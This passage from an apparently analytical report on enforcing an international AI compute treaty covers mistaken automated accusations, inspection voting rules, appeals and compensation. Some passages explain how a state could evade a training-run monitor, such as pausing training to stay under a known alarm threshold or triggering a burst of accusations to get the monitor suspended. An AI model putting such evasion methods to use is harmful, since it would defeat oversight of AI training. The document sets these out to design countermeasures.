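If harm is proportional to the size of the penalty, a partial penalty, such as half the sanctions for a 50% probability of guilt, is never better than both no penalty and the full penalty. Below the threshold probability, no penalty is better, and above it the full penalty is better. A partial penalty makes sense only if the harm to an innocent state grows faster than the penalty does, perhaps because the state can give up its least valuable uses of chips first. If that harm grows with the square of the penalty's size, and *A* equals *B*, the best response to a 50% probability of guilt is half the penalty, and the best response to 25% is a sixth.

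The treaty body can also penalise a smaller breach that it has proved, as the International Court of Justice did when Albania failed to warn ships. An operator that filed no declaration could face the penalty for that omission while the suspicion of secret training remained unresolved. Either kind of partial penalty requires a judgement about what the evidence proves, so an AI enforcer should not impose one on its own.

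### Whether to publish the thresholds

A cheater who knows the exact alarm threshold can stay just below it. If the monitor reports any steady training pattern that lasts ten days, the operator can train for nine, stop for a day and continue. At the example plutonium plant, with an alarm threshold of 132 kg and a standard deviation of 80 kg, a thief who knew both figures could calculate that taking 52 kg in a year would have only a 16% chance of triggering an alarm.

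Keeping the threshold secret makes it harder for a compliant operator to avoid or explain false alarms. An accused state could not tell whether a drifting meter would be enough to cross it. Secrecy can also hide a badly chosen setting for years. It may not stop a well-resourced cheater, because governments have spies and can test how a monitor responds. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the system, as long as the key stays secret. The same principle suggests that a treaty monitor should remain effective even if others learn how it works.

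Much of the conflict disappears if the treaty makes the penalty thresholds public but keeps the exact sensor settings unpredictable. Knowing the probability needed for a pause or a sanction does not help anyone hide a training run. The settings that trigger a sensor alarm can vary at random within a published range. If the monitor each time picks a limit that is a whole number of days from five to ten, each equally likely, an operator that trains for seven days has a 50% chance of triggering the alarm and cannot plan around the exact limit.

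An accused state would still need to know the actual setting to defend itself. The treaty body could disclose it to the state's experts after an accusation and then choose a new one. To prevent anyone from changing the setting to fit the case, the body could publish a cryptographic commitment beforehand, a string of characters that conceals the setting but lets the experts verify it later.

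## Treaty procedures that stop mistaken or frivolous accusations

Arms-control treaties limit weak accusations with rules on who may accuse, what evidence the accuser must supply, how long the accused state has to answer and how many governments must agree. They do not specify how probable a breach must be before members may act. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty both let one state request an inspection of another, but they have opposite rules for what happens when governments disagree about the request.

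### Chemical weapons: inspect unless the Council objects

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, routinely inspects plants that members have declared. A member that suspects another of hiding something elsewhere can request a challenge inspection of any place the other state controls.

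*Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, the treaty text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, gives the OPCW's 41-state Executive Council 12 hours to stop a requested inspection. The Council can stop it only if three-quarters of all its members, or 31, vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The Council's discussion must not delay the inspectors, and the accused state could get as little as 12 hours' notice of their arrival.

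Eleven members can therefore keep an inspection going by voting against a block, abstaining or staying away. The accuser and the accused cannot vote, but if both hold seats they still count towards the 41 members, so nine others are enough.

### Nuclear tests: wait until the Council agrees

The test-ban treaty reverses this default, though it is not in force and nobody has used its inspection procedure. The *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Centre for International Law, 1996) requires at least 30 votes from its 51-member Executive Council within 96 hours of an inspection request. The director-general must pass the request to the accused state within six hours, and the state then has 72 hours to explain the event. That leaves the Council at least 18 hours to consider the explanation. If the Council approves the inspection, inspectors must reach the country within six days of the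 request.

An abstention has the same effect as a vote against. If 31 members find a request convincing but two of them abstain to avoid offending the accused state, the inspection fails by one vote.

The table applies both rules to the same divisions of opinion, assuming that undecided members do not vote.

| Members' view of the request | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test-ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
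| 70% want an inspection, 20% oppose it, 10% undecided | Inspection: 8 votes to stop it, 31 needed | Inspection: 36 votes for it, 30 needed |
| 40% want an inspection, 40% oppose it, 20% undecided | Inspection: 16 votes to stop it, 31 needed | No inspection: 20 votes for it, 30 needed |
| 20% want an inspection, 70% oppose it, 10% undecided | Inspection: 29 votes to stop it, 31 needed | No inspection: 10 votes for it, 30 needed |

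When the chemical-weapons Council is divided, the accused state may have to admit inspectors on evidence that most members find unconvincing. A divided test-ban Council instead leaves all the other parties with the risk that a real explosion goes unexamined. A later vote may come too late, because aftershocks die away and some telltale radioactive elements decay quickly, as CTBTO's *On-site inspection* explains.

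The chemical-weapons default resembles snapback, but a deadlock under it leads to an inspection, which harms an innocent state much less than sanctions do. The case for requiring a vote is stronger under the test-ban treaty because its inspections are much larger. A challenge inspection lasts up to 84 hours, while a test-ban inspection can last 60 days, or 130 with an extension. A test-ban inspection can also cover 1,000 square kilometres and normally involve up to 40 inspectors, according to a commentary in the Federation of American Scientists' *On-Site Inspections*.

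Inspectors in a test-ban inspection report on their progress within 25 days of its approval, and the inspection then continues unless 26 of the Council's 51 members vote to stop it. If the inspectors later recommend ending it early, the Council needs 34 votes to keep it going. An innocent state's rivals would therefore find it hard to prolong an inspection after the inspectors had stopped finding anything.

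### Evidence and explanations

*Part X Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires the accuser to name the accused state, the site, the point of entry and the provision it thinks the state has broken, and to supply "all appropriate information" behind its suspicion. The test-ban treaty is stricter about evidence. Inspection requests must be based on data from the treaty's monitoring network, technical information from a state's own satellites or sensors, or both. This appears to rule out a request based only on a spy's or a defector's word. Under such a rule, the refugees' stories about yellow rain could not have triggered an inspection by themselves.

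Both treaties encourage governments to ask for an explanation before they ask for an inspection. A state has ten days to answer another member's question under the Chemical Weapons Convention and 48 hours under the test-ban treaty. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the state that asked can ask the treaty's Council to obtain a better one. The chemical-weapons Council can also have experts examine the evidence.

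According to Greengarden's *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, China, Iran and Russia have argued that a state must exhaust consultation before it requests a challenge inspection. The European Union replied that the negotiators had replaced "shall" with "should, whenever possible". One round of direct questions and one through the Executive Council could take 22 days. The accused government could use that time to find records that clear it or, if it is guilty, to clean the site.

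### Protecting secrets during an inspection

Under managed access, a state facing a challenge inspection can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit laboratory tests to checking for chemicals on the treaty's lists or their breakdown products. It must still make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it hid is unrelated to chemical weapons.

The state can also dispute the boundary of the site. If it and the inspectors cannot agree within 72 hours of the team's arrival at the site, the state's boundary stands, though it must include the whole area that the accuser named. The state must let the inspectors into the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. Within 12 hours of that arrival, it must start recording the vehicles that leave the site, to limit what it can smuggle out before the inspectors get in.

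Some of these protections would not suit a data centre. Logging off the computers would defeat the inspection, because the inspectors have come to examine them. The limit on laboratory tests would be easier to adapt. Inspectors could re-run declared work on a machine inside the building that reports only whether the results match, so that no code or data leaves the site.

Neither treaty allows nationals of the accuser or the accused on the inspection team. The accuser can propose an observer. If the inspected state refuses the observer, the inspectors record the refusal in their report.

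### Penalties for abusive requests

If the test-ban Council rejects an inspection request as frivolous or abusive, it must consider whether to penalise the accusing state. It can charge that state for the inspection preparations and suspend its rights to request inspections and to sit on the Council. The chemical-weapons Council reviews each request after the inspection and can consider making an abusive accuser pay some of the costs.

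Neither treaty penalises a state for requesting an inspection merely because inspectors find nothing. Suppose a government would gain 100 by exposing a breach and lose 25 if inspectors found nothing. On average, it would benefit from requesting an inspection if it was more than 20% sure of a breach. If it lost 100 for a failed request, it would need to be more than 50% sure. A penalty for honest mistakes would therefore deter many requests that deserved an inspection.

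### The IAEA's chain of decisions

In the IAEA's system, no government has to make an accusation. Inspectors report an unexplained discrepancy to headquarters, and agency staff ask the state to explain it. If the answers do not settle the matter, the Director General takes it to the 35-state Board of Governors, which must give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. If the Board finds non-compliance, it reports the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose binding sanctions.

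These steps took almost four years in Iran's case. IAEA officials first visited the Natanz enrichment plant in February 2003. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, by 22 votes to one, with 12 abstentions, and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006. The Council imposed sanctions that December. The delay gave inspectors time to resolve most of the suspicion about the uranium particles, but Iran had resumed enrichment before any sanctions took effect.

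The Board can also decide that a breach does not deserve a formal finding. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium four years earlier. The Board expressed serious concern but did not find South Korea in non-compliance. This discretion can spare a state a heavy penalty for a small offence, but it can also favour states with powerful allies.

### Private talks between Washington and Moscow

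In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission, where delegates from both discussed compliance with their first agreements to limit nuclear weapons. No higher board judged their complaints. Later treaties between the two countries created similar bodies.

In 1973 the United States noticed new silos of an unfamiliar design at Soviet missile bases. The two countries had agreed to stop building launchers for intercontinental missiles, so extra missile silos would have been a breach. Soviet delegates said the silos were for launch-control posts, from which crews would fire missiles in other silos. Further American intelligence supported this explanation, and Washington accepted it.

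The commission met in private, so a government could drop a complaint without embarrassment. By contrast, American officials made the yellow rain accusation publicly and never withdrew it. But private talks had little effect on a government that kept denying a real breach. In 1983 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where a 1972 treaty did not allow one. Moscow claimed the radar was for tracking satellites and admitted the violation only in 1989.

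### The inspection that nobody had requested

By July 2025 no state had requested a challenge inspection, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). No state had used the treaty's separate procedure for investigating alleged chemical attacks either. Governments had instead asked the OPCW for ad hoc missions, including in Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

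Syria is the hardest case to explain. It joined the convention in 2013, and investigators later found that its forces had kept using chemical weapons. Greengarden, writing as a law student, calculated that the Council would probably not have blocked a request, because eleven members were enough to prevent a block and at least twelve had condemned Syria's attacks and supported American-led airstrikes against it.

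Greengarden suggests possible reasons why no country requested an inspection, and none of them concerns the vote. The accuser might have had to reveal intelligence sources. Syria might have demanded an inspection in return or refused to admit the team. If the inspectors had found nothing, President Bashar al-Assad could have claimed that they had cleared him. These reasons are Greengarden's interpretation, which draws on earlier scholars, and not explanations that governments gave.

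In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed three Syrian sites, hitting a research centre at Barzah with 76 missiles. OPCW inspectors had visited Barzah twice the previous year and seen nothing that broke the treaty, though they did not inspect every area on the first visit. Syria had more than five weeks' warning of that visit because it postponed the original date. The three governments bombed the centre while its contents were still in dispute, instead of using a challenge inspection, which could have come with 12 hours' warning and included monitoring of vehicles leaving the site.

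The OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021 without ever holding a challenge inspection, according to the Washington think tank FDD (2025). After Assad fell in December 2024, the new authorities cooperated. In January 2026 inspectors visited a military base that held undeclared items, some of which might count as chemical weapons (OPCW, 2026). In May the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of undeclared chemical munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, according to AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Syria amended its declaration in June, but 19 of the 26 issues OPCW staff had raised were still unresolved at the end of that month, according to SNHR, a Syrian human rights organisation.

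The long-standing suspicion that Syria had hidden weapons was therefore correct. However, the munitions found in May 2026 came from other parts of the country, so they do not show that an inspection of Barzah in 2018 would have found any.

### The 1998 rehearsal

In October 1998, American and Russian specialists met in Snezhinsk, a Russian town with a nuclear weapons laboratory, and rehearsed two test-ban inspections on paper. Each country invented a case and played the accused state while the other played the inspectors.

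In the Russian case, the accused state said a blast at an open-cast mine had caused a magnitude 4.0 tremor. The American team's seismometers recorded 84 events on the third and fourth days, but only one appeared at more than one station. The team realised that much of the rest was local noise from sources such as heavy machinery, and began to count only events that several stations had recorded. The instruments also detected radioactive caesium at a waste store, which could be explained without a nuclear test. The team eventually located a nuclear explosion.

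The American case included two innocent explanations: a mine that had accidentally set off all its charges at once, and a nearby earthquake reported in the news. The Russian team laid out 30 seismometers and soon detected aftershocks, but the stations were too far apart to locate them precisely. The team detected argon-37, a radioactive gas that forms when neutrons from a nuclear explosion strike calcium in the ground, on day 21. The inspectors' first progress report to the Council would have been due only four days later.

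Both teams found the explosion site, which is encouraging for detection. But both cases involved a real nuclear explosion, so the exercise could not show whether inspectors would clear an innocent state. It also started when the inspectors arrived in the country, so it did not test whether 30 governments would have voted to send them.

### When filters deter justified accusations

Jonathan Tucker, an arms-control specialist whom Greengarden quotes, warned that the longer governments went without using challenge inspections, the more politically charged a request would become and the more proof others would expect. The Syrian case supports him. It also shows that making the vote easier may not help much, since the Chemical Weapons Convention already has a voting rule that strongly favours the accuser, and its members still did not request a challenge inspection in 28 years.

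It may have failed to attract requests for other reasons. Ad hoc missions gave governments a less confrontational way to investigate, and in some disputes the accuser may have had too little evidence. But if governments hold back mainly because accusing another state is politically risky, a treaty should reduce that risk instead of loosening the vote. Greengarden suggests that several states make a request together, so that the accused finds it harder to retaliate against any one of them. A treaty could also let its own staff start an inspection. The OPCW's staff cannot do this, as its director-general reminded members in a statement to the Council after OPCW (2025) had recorded growing concern about alleged attacks.

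A treaty body could also mix suspected sites with sites it picks at random. If it visited 40 data centres a year and only five were under suspicion, a visit would be little reason to suspect the host, and the accuser would not have to be named publicly. The inspectors would spend most of their time at sites nobody suspected, but they would also learn from those visits how often the monitor raises false alarms.

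### When software files the accusations

These procedures depend on accusations being rare. In the earlier example of 500 data centres, the electricity monitor raised 199 alarms a year. If each led to a request and the Council spent the full 96 hours on each, one at a time, it would need 796 days to deal with one year's alarms. Even at 12 hours each, it would need about 100 days.

If the Council could not keep up, most cases would end in the default outcome. Under the chemical-weapons rule, nearly every false alarm would lead to an inspection, while under the test-ban rule, nearly every real breach would go uninspected along with the false alarms.

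The test-ban treaty also lets a state refuse a second inspection while one is under way. This protects a compliant state from harassment, but it limits 60-day inspections to six a year. A state with fifty sites could expect about 18 false alarms, enough for three years of inspections. A cheater could also run suspicious but legal jobs at its permitted sites to delay the inspection of its secret one.

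Managed access would still work even with a very large number of accusations, because it depends on arrangements at each site and not on the Council. Evidence requirements can also still work if software checks them. A treaty could require the software to reject any automated accusation that lacks the original readings, a recent calibration record and a reading from a second, independent sensor. Requiring only a complete form would achieve little, since software can fill in a form as easily for a false alarm as for a true one.

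An automated system can easily send requests for clarification, but people have to answer them. The five-minute power detector would raise 144 false flags a day for a state with fifty sites. If each flag led to a request that took two hours to answer, the state would need 36 people working full time. If the treaty treated late answers as suspicious, a compliant state could look guilty because it was short of staff. The monthly limit proposed earlier for automated checks could also cover these requests.

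Penalties for abuse would need the most redesign, because software has no money or Council seat to lose. The treaty could suspend a monitor's right to accuse if inspectors confirmed fewer than five of its last 20 accusations. A monitor whose accusations were true 8% of the time would fail that test 98% of the time, and one at 89% would almost never fail. But if a monitor deterred all cheating, all its accusations would be false, so it would fail too. Comparing the number of false accusations with the number expected would be fairer. With the independent traffic test, the 500-site monitor should produce about two false accusations a year, so ten in a year would be a clear sign of a fault.

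The Council can still vote on serious cases if another step first reduces the number of alarms. The ladder of responses described earlier would cut the 199 alarms to about 18 a year. At 96 hours each, those would take 72 days, and members could read the evidence for each. As in the IAEA's system, staff would settle most discrepancies, and an official would have to sign any accusation that reached the Council. A government should also be able to adopt an accusation that the staff had dropped, since staff may be reluctant to offend a powerful state.

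The 500-site monitor normally raises an alarm about once every two days. If it flagged 60 sites in 20 countries on the same morning, the most likely cause would be a bad software update. The Council could then vote once on whether the monitor was working instead of voting 60 times on whether states were cheating. If the Council suspended the monitor, it should stop only the accusations and let the monitor keep recording data. Otherwise, a cheating state could trigger a burst of accusations to escape observation.

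## Appeals, reversal and compensation

Some false accusations will get past every filter, so the accused state needs a way to overturn them. The time limit for an appeal should start only once the state knows what the monitor flagged, when, and under which rule. The state also needs the raw readings, the alarm threshold and the calibration records, because it cannot test the accusation from a summary alone. The reviewer must be independent of the system and of the office that runs it, and must decide by a deadline. The treaty must also state whether penalties are suspended until the reviewer decides the appeal (suspensive effect). The reviewer needs the power to cancel the penalty, order repair of the damage and have the fault corrected at every other site it affected.

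A right to appeal can be of little use without timely notice and a way to correct the rule for everyone affected. Many people accused by Michigan's fraud software found out too late to appeal, and successful appeals against Australia's Robodebt did not change the rule for anyone else.

No state has yet had to appeal against an automated treaty-monitoring system. The closest existing appeals procedures are for people on the UN's terrorism list and athletes who fail a drug test.

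### Kadi and the terrorism list

In October 2001 a UN Security Council committee put Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people linked to Osama bin Laden and al-Qaida. The European Union froze his assets, as the UN's rules required. Neither body told him what the evidence was, and the UN had no court or independent reviewer he could appeal to.

In September 2008 the European Court of Justice ruled that the EU had violated Yassin Kadi's rights to be heard and to have a court review its decision to freeze his assets, even though the EU was carrying out a UN measure. The court left the freeze in place for up to three months so that he could not move his money before the EU corrected its procedure. The EU then sent him the UN sanctions committee's summary of its reasons, considered his comments and kept him on its list.

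Kadi won again in 2013. The court held that the EU had to show that its reasons were well founded, and that he did not have to disprove them. Judges could examine secret evidence, but if the authorities withheld it, the judges had to decide on the evidence they had. Most of the allegations were specific enough for Kadi to answer, but the EU had produced no evidence to support them against his answers. The judgment does not establish that he was innocent. The UN committee had already removed him from its list in October 2012, after nearly 11 years.

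The Security Council had created an Ombudsperson in December 2009, partly because of such lawsuits. The Ombudsperson reviews requests for removal from this one list, which now also covers Islamic State. For each request, the Ombudsperson collects information from governments, interviews the petitioner and recommends whether to remove the name. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days unless the whole committee agrees to keep it or a member takes the matter to the Security Council. The sanctions stay in force in the meantime.

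By 28 March 2025, the committee had decided 105 requests that went through the whole process and granted 72 (69%), according to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur* (2025). It removed another name in June 2025, according to a press release reprinted in Bahamas Customs' *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry* (2025).

The Ombudsperson asks whether a listing is justified now, so the 69% does not measure the proportion of listings that were mistaken. Someone who belonged on the list in 2003 may deserve removal today. Lionel Dumont, whom the committee removed in February 2025, had been convicted in France for his part in a violent gang of Islamist militants. People with weak cases may also be less likely to apply, and others may not know that they can. The Ombudsperson, Richard Malanjum, thought that ignorance of the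 procedure might explain why some regions sent few requests.

Three cases that the committee decided between October 2024 and March 2025 took 12 to 14 months each. In another, the Ombudsperson, Malanjum, had to cancel an interview with the petitioner and extend the process by two months because the UN had no money for his travel. He announced his resignation in March 2025. A reviewer whose salary and staff depend on the organisation under review is only partly independent of it. Malanjum's contract depended on the approval of the UN's budget, and the UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2023) pointed out that the Ombudsperson had no managerial authority over the staff who supported the office.

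### Evidence the accused cannot see

The Ombudsperson can read some classified evidence under 22 information-sharing agreements with governments, but petitioners cannot see it. They receive a redacted copy of the Ombudsperson's report after the decision, and the full version stays confidential. Malanjum was wary of publishing more because governments might then share less in future cases.

A partial remedy is to let a security-cleared lawyer read the evidence on the accused person's behalf. Britain did this for foreigners it had detained as terrorism suspects, but in 2009 the European Court of Human Rights found that it was not enough when detainees knew too little about the allegations to give their lawyer useful instructions.

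Secrecy should be a problem less often with a treaty monitor, because the accused state's own data centre produced the readings and showing them to that state reveals little. It becomes a problem when an accuser adds a spy's report or an intercepted message. A treaty could let such material trigger an inspection but bar any penalty based on it alone, which would give the accuser a reason to find evidence it can show.

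### The second bottle

Anti-doping officials divide an athlete's urine or blood between two bottles, A and B. If a laboratory finds a banned substance in the A sample, the athlete can demand a test of the B sample and send a representative to watch. If the B sample does not confirm the result, the finding is withdrawn.

The World Anti-Doping Code, which most sports follow, largely favours the accuser. Athletes are responsible for whatever is in their bodies, whether or not they meant to take it, so a confirmed positive normally proves the offence. The Code presumes that accredited laboratories followed proper procedures. To rebut this, the athlete must show a departure from the rules that could reasonably have caused the result, and the accuser must then show that it did not. An athlete who wants a shorter ban usually has to explain how the substance got there. For many drugs, a suspension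 begins after a positive A sample, and time served counts towards the ban. International cases can go to the Court of Arbitration for Sport in Lausanne, where each side normally chooses one of three arbitrators.

The second bottle protects against a mix-up or contamination that affected only the first. It did not help Diane Modahl, a British 800-metre runner whose sample from a meeting in Lisbon in June 1994 showed an extremely high level of testosterone. The B sample confirmed the result, and the British federation banned her for four years. Her defence found that the laboratory had left the urine in both bottles unrefrigerated in hot weather, and scientists showed that bacteria could produce testosterone in such conditions. An independent appeal panel cleared her in July 1995.

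Modahl then sued the federation for her losses, but her claim failed. In 2001 the Court of Appeal in London held that the process as a whole, including the appeal that had cleared her, had been fair. Her successful appeal therefore restored her right to race but did not bring her compensation for the year she had lost.

A treaty monitor could seal a copy of the raw readings at the site, where neither side could alter it, much as anti-doping authorities keep a B sample. Experts from both sides could open the copy after an accusation. This would expose tampering or an error in later processing, but not a badly calibrated meter, which would have put the same wrong figures into both copies.

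### Running the same model again

If a language model helped to reach the finding, the easiest appeal would be to run it again on the same file. The model should return much the same answer unless its random settings are on, in which case the answer can change but is still based on the same training and evidence.

Suppose a model reads the files of 1,000 compliant sites, 50 of which contain a misleading document. On each run, it has a 90% chance of accusing each of those 50 sites and a 0.5% chance of accusing each of the others through random error. The first run produces about 50 false accusations, 45 of them from the misleading files. A second run confirms about 41 of the 50. If reviewers instead take the majority of five new runs, they uphold about 45, because repetition removes random errors but makes systematic ones look more certain.

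A second run can still find chance errors and check that the logged answer is genuine. But a real appeal has to add something the model did not have, such as the operator's job records or a person who reads the original documents and knows how the site works.

### Acting before the appeal or after it

Whether a penalty waits for the appeal should depend on how reversible it is. Nobody can undo a missile strike or rebuild a destroyed chip, so a later review can only assign blame. Irreversible penalties should wait, except in the rare emergency where nothing milder would work. Sanctions can usually wait too. Shutting down chips need not wait, because the breach may be over before the reviewers meet, and they can switch the chips back on if the shutdown was a mistake.

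A challenge to an EU measure does not automatically suspend it, but the EU courts can suspend it if the applicant has an arguable case and would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm.

When a penalty takes effect before it is reviewed, the deadline for the review matters as much as who conducts it. If reviewing a mistaken shutdown of 100,000 chips took 13 months, about as long as those three Ombudsperson cases, it would cost an innocent operator some $1.9 billion at the rent of $2 per chip-hour used earlier. A shutdown should therefore end automatically if the reviewers miss their deadline.

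If a penalty is suspended during an appeal, a guilty state can benefit from delay. The World Trade Organization lets a government retaliate against an illegal trade barrier only after the case is over, including any appeal to its Appellate Body. In December 2019 that body became unable to hear new appeals because the United States had blocked appointments to it. A losing government could then block a ruling by filing an appeal that nobody would hear. Indonesia did so in December 2022, after losing a case about its ban on exporting nickel ore. An appeals process that suspends penalties needs a review body that no single party can shut down, and a rule for what happens if no such body is available.

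### Who is responsible for a mistaken penalty

Under international law, a state injured by another's breach may respond with countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be illegal, such as suspending a treaty obligation. The UN's International Law Commission set out the rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Countermeasures must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. The injured state normally has to demand compliance and offer to negotiate first. According to the commission's commentary, a state that takes countermeasures based on its own assessment "does so at its own risk". If the accused state did not commit the breach, the countermeasure is itself a breach, and the state that took it owes full reparation.

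This is harder to apply to a jointly built machine. If a government imposes sanctions after reading the monitor's finding, it has made the decision itself and bears the risk. If the machine disables the chips by itself, no government has made an assessment. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article published by the Institute for Law & AI, considers AI agents that obey their governments except where an order would break a treaty, and argues that the law should attribute such agents' acts to the state that deploys them. That rule is sensible for one government's agent, but several states deploy a joint monitor, and one of them may be the accused.

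When several states commit the same wrong, the commission's articles allow the injured state to hold each of them responsible. Australia, Britain and New Zealand had jointly administered the Pacific island of Nauru, where phosphate mining ruined much of the land. In 1992 the International Court of Justice allowed Nauru to sue Australia alone. Australia settled for A$107 million, and the other two later contributed A$12 million each. A state whose chips a joint monitor had wrongly disabled might likewise claim compensation from one of the monitor's operators and leave the operators to divide the cost among themselves.

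The operators could avoid being sued in national courts by giving the monitor to an international organisation, which usually has immunity there. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, and about 10,000 people died. The UN refused to consider the victims' claims, and American courts upheld its immunity.

The gap is even larger if the treaty itself authorises the penalty. A state that joins a treaty with automatic shutdowns consents to them in advance. A shutdown that followed the agreed procedure may therefore be legal even if the accusation was false, in which case the general duty to make reparation would not apply. An innocent state could then recover its losses only if the treaty provided for compensation for honest mistakes.

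### Paying for mistakes

Proving a breach of the law does not guarantee compensation. In the Oil Platforms case, the International Court of Justice rejected the American justification for attacking Iranian oil platforms but awarded Iran nothing, because the treaty Iran relied on protected commerce between the two countries and the platforms were not contributing to any at the time.

In 2011 the EU put an Iranian company, Safa Nicu Sepahan, on a sanctions list over Iran's nuclear programme without evidence to support its allegation against the company. The EU's judges awarded Safa Nicu €50,000 for the damage to its reputation, but rejected its claim for more than €7 million in business losses because it had not proved that the listing caused them. A treaty could avoid disputes over losses by fixing the compensation in advance, for instance at the market rent for each hour that a chip was wrongly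 disabled.

In the 500-site example, compensating sites at $2 per chip-hour for a day's stoppage after every false alarm would cost about $175,000 a year per 10,000-chip site. Adding the independent traffic test would reduce this to less than $2,000, so whoever paid the compensation would have a strong reason to add it.

Compensation can also restore a state's reason to comply. In the earlier example of frequent false alarms, with a penalty of 100, a state could expect −5 if it complied and 5 if it cheated. If a treaty body repays 80% of every mistaken penalty, a compliant state can expect 19 and a cheater still 5. But this incentive depends on accurate appeals. If one in five penalized cheaters also won its appeal and received the same refund, a cheater could expect 19.4, slightly more than a compliant state.

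Governments should set aside money for compensation before a mistake happens, because a government that has just accused a rival will be reluctant to pay. The United States and Iran addressed this problem in 1981, when they set up a tribunal in The Hague to settle claims arising from the Iranian revolution. Iran left $1 billion of its unfrozen assets in an account to pay successful American claimants and had to top it up whenever it fell below $500 million.

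### Dispute clauses in the MIRI draft

Under the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, a state with a concern about another notifies that state, the head of the treaty's technical body and the Executive Council. The accused state must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that does not settle the matter, the Council can help adjudicate it, ask for more documents and hold closed technical sessions. If the Council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force.

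Scher and colleagues hope these short deadlines will persuade governments to wait for a ruling before they attack, though they accept that no agreement can force a government to wait. The accused must answer within days, but the Council has no deadline for its ruling, which may take months.

A state that suffers a mistaken attack can use the same procedure to complain. The Council must review every attack, and if it finds one unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can apply the same list of measures to the attacker, none of which compensates the victim. The Council may also have recommended the attack it is reviewing. The commentary on the draft mentions the International Court of Justice, but the dispute clause does not give a state the right to take its case there.

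The version from If Anyone Builds It gives states a little more protection against the treaty's own agency. A government must report a medium-sized training run in advance, and the run can go ahead if the agency has not replied after 30 days. The agency can extend that period as often as it likes, but the government can appeal to the agency's director or the Council against excessive delay. If the agency sees worrying capabilities during a run, it can also order a pause for as long as it thinks necessary, and the draft provides no specific appeal against that order. The general dispute clause is a poor substitute because it is written for complaints by one state against another.

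This version handles evidence better than its dispute clause suggests. If the agency concludes that a declared run broke the treaty, it must give all the parties, including the accused, enough information to judge for themselves.

### Correcting the threshold

An appeal can improve the monitoring system as well as help the accused. In 2011 the Estonian skier Andrus Veerpalu tested positive for growth hormone, and the International Ski Federation banned him for three years. The Court of Arbitration for Sport overturned the ban in 2013. The arbitrators accepted that the test was sound in principle and thought many signs suggested he had used the hormone. But the federation had not proved its claim that the alarm threshold had a false-alarm probability of about one in 10,000. The studies used to set the threshold had too few samples and excluded some of them inconsistently. Anti-doping scientists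 later recalculated the threshold from more data.

A treaty body can look for faults that affect several sites without waiting for an appeal if it logs every reading, the software version and threshold in force, the outcome of each review and the cause of each error. When a reviewer finds that a software update caused a false alarm, the body could use the log to find other sites with the same update and reopen their cases, even if they had not appealed.

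Using the log to adjust the threshold is harder. A year of daily tests at 500 sites produces 182,500 scores. To cut the false-alarm probability from 0.1% to 0.01%, the body would set the threshold so that about 18 compliant scores exceeded it. With so few scores above the threshold, its estimate of the false-alarm probability could easily be off by a quarter. In the earlier example, the same year also contained about 18 real breaches, most with high scores. If the body mistook those for compliant scores, it would set the threshold too high and miss similar breaches afterwards. It should use only scores from days that inspectors have checked.

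Appeals also push the threshold up, because accused states appeal against false alarms but missed breaches lead to no appeals. A body that raised the threshold after every appeal it lost would eventually have a monitor that flagged no one. To counter this, it could run known training jobs at volunteer sites, as Kimpson recommended for chip monitors, and record how many the monitor missed.

Any emergency correction should expire unless someone confirms it. Under the *If Anyone Builds It* treaty, the agency's director can change the size limit on training runs immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. The same rule would suit alarm thresholds, because it would prevent a hurried correction after one embarrassing mistake from becoming permanent without review.
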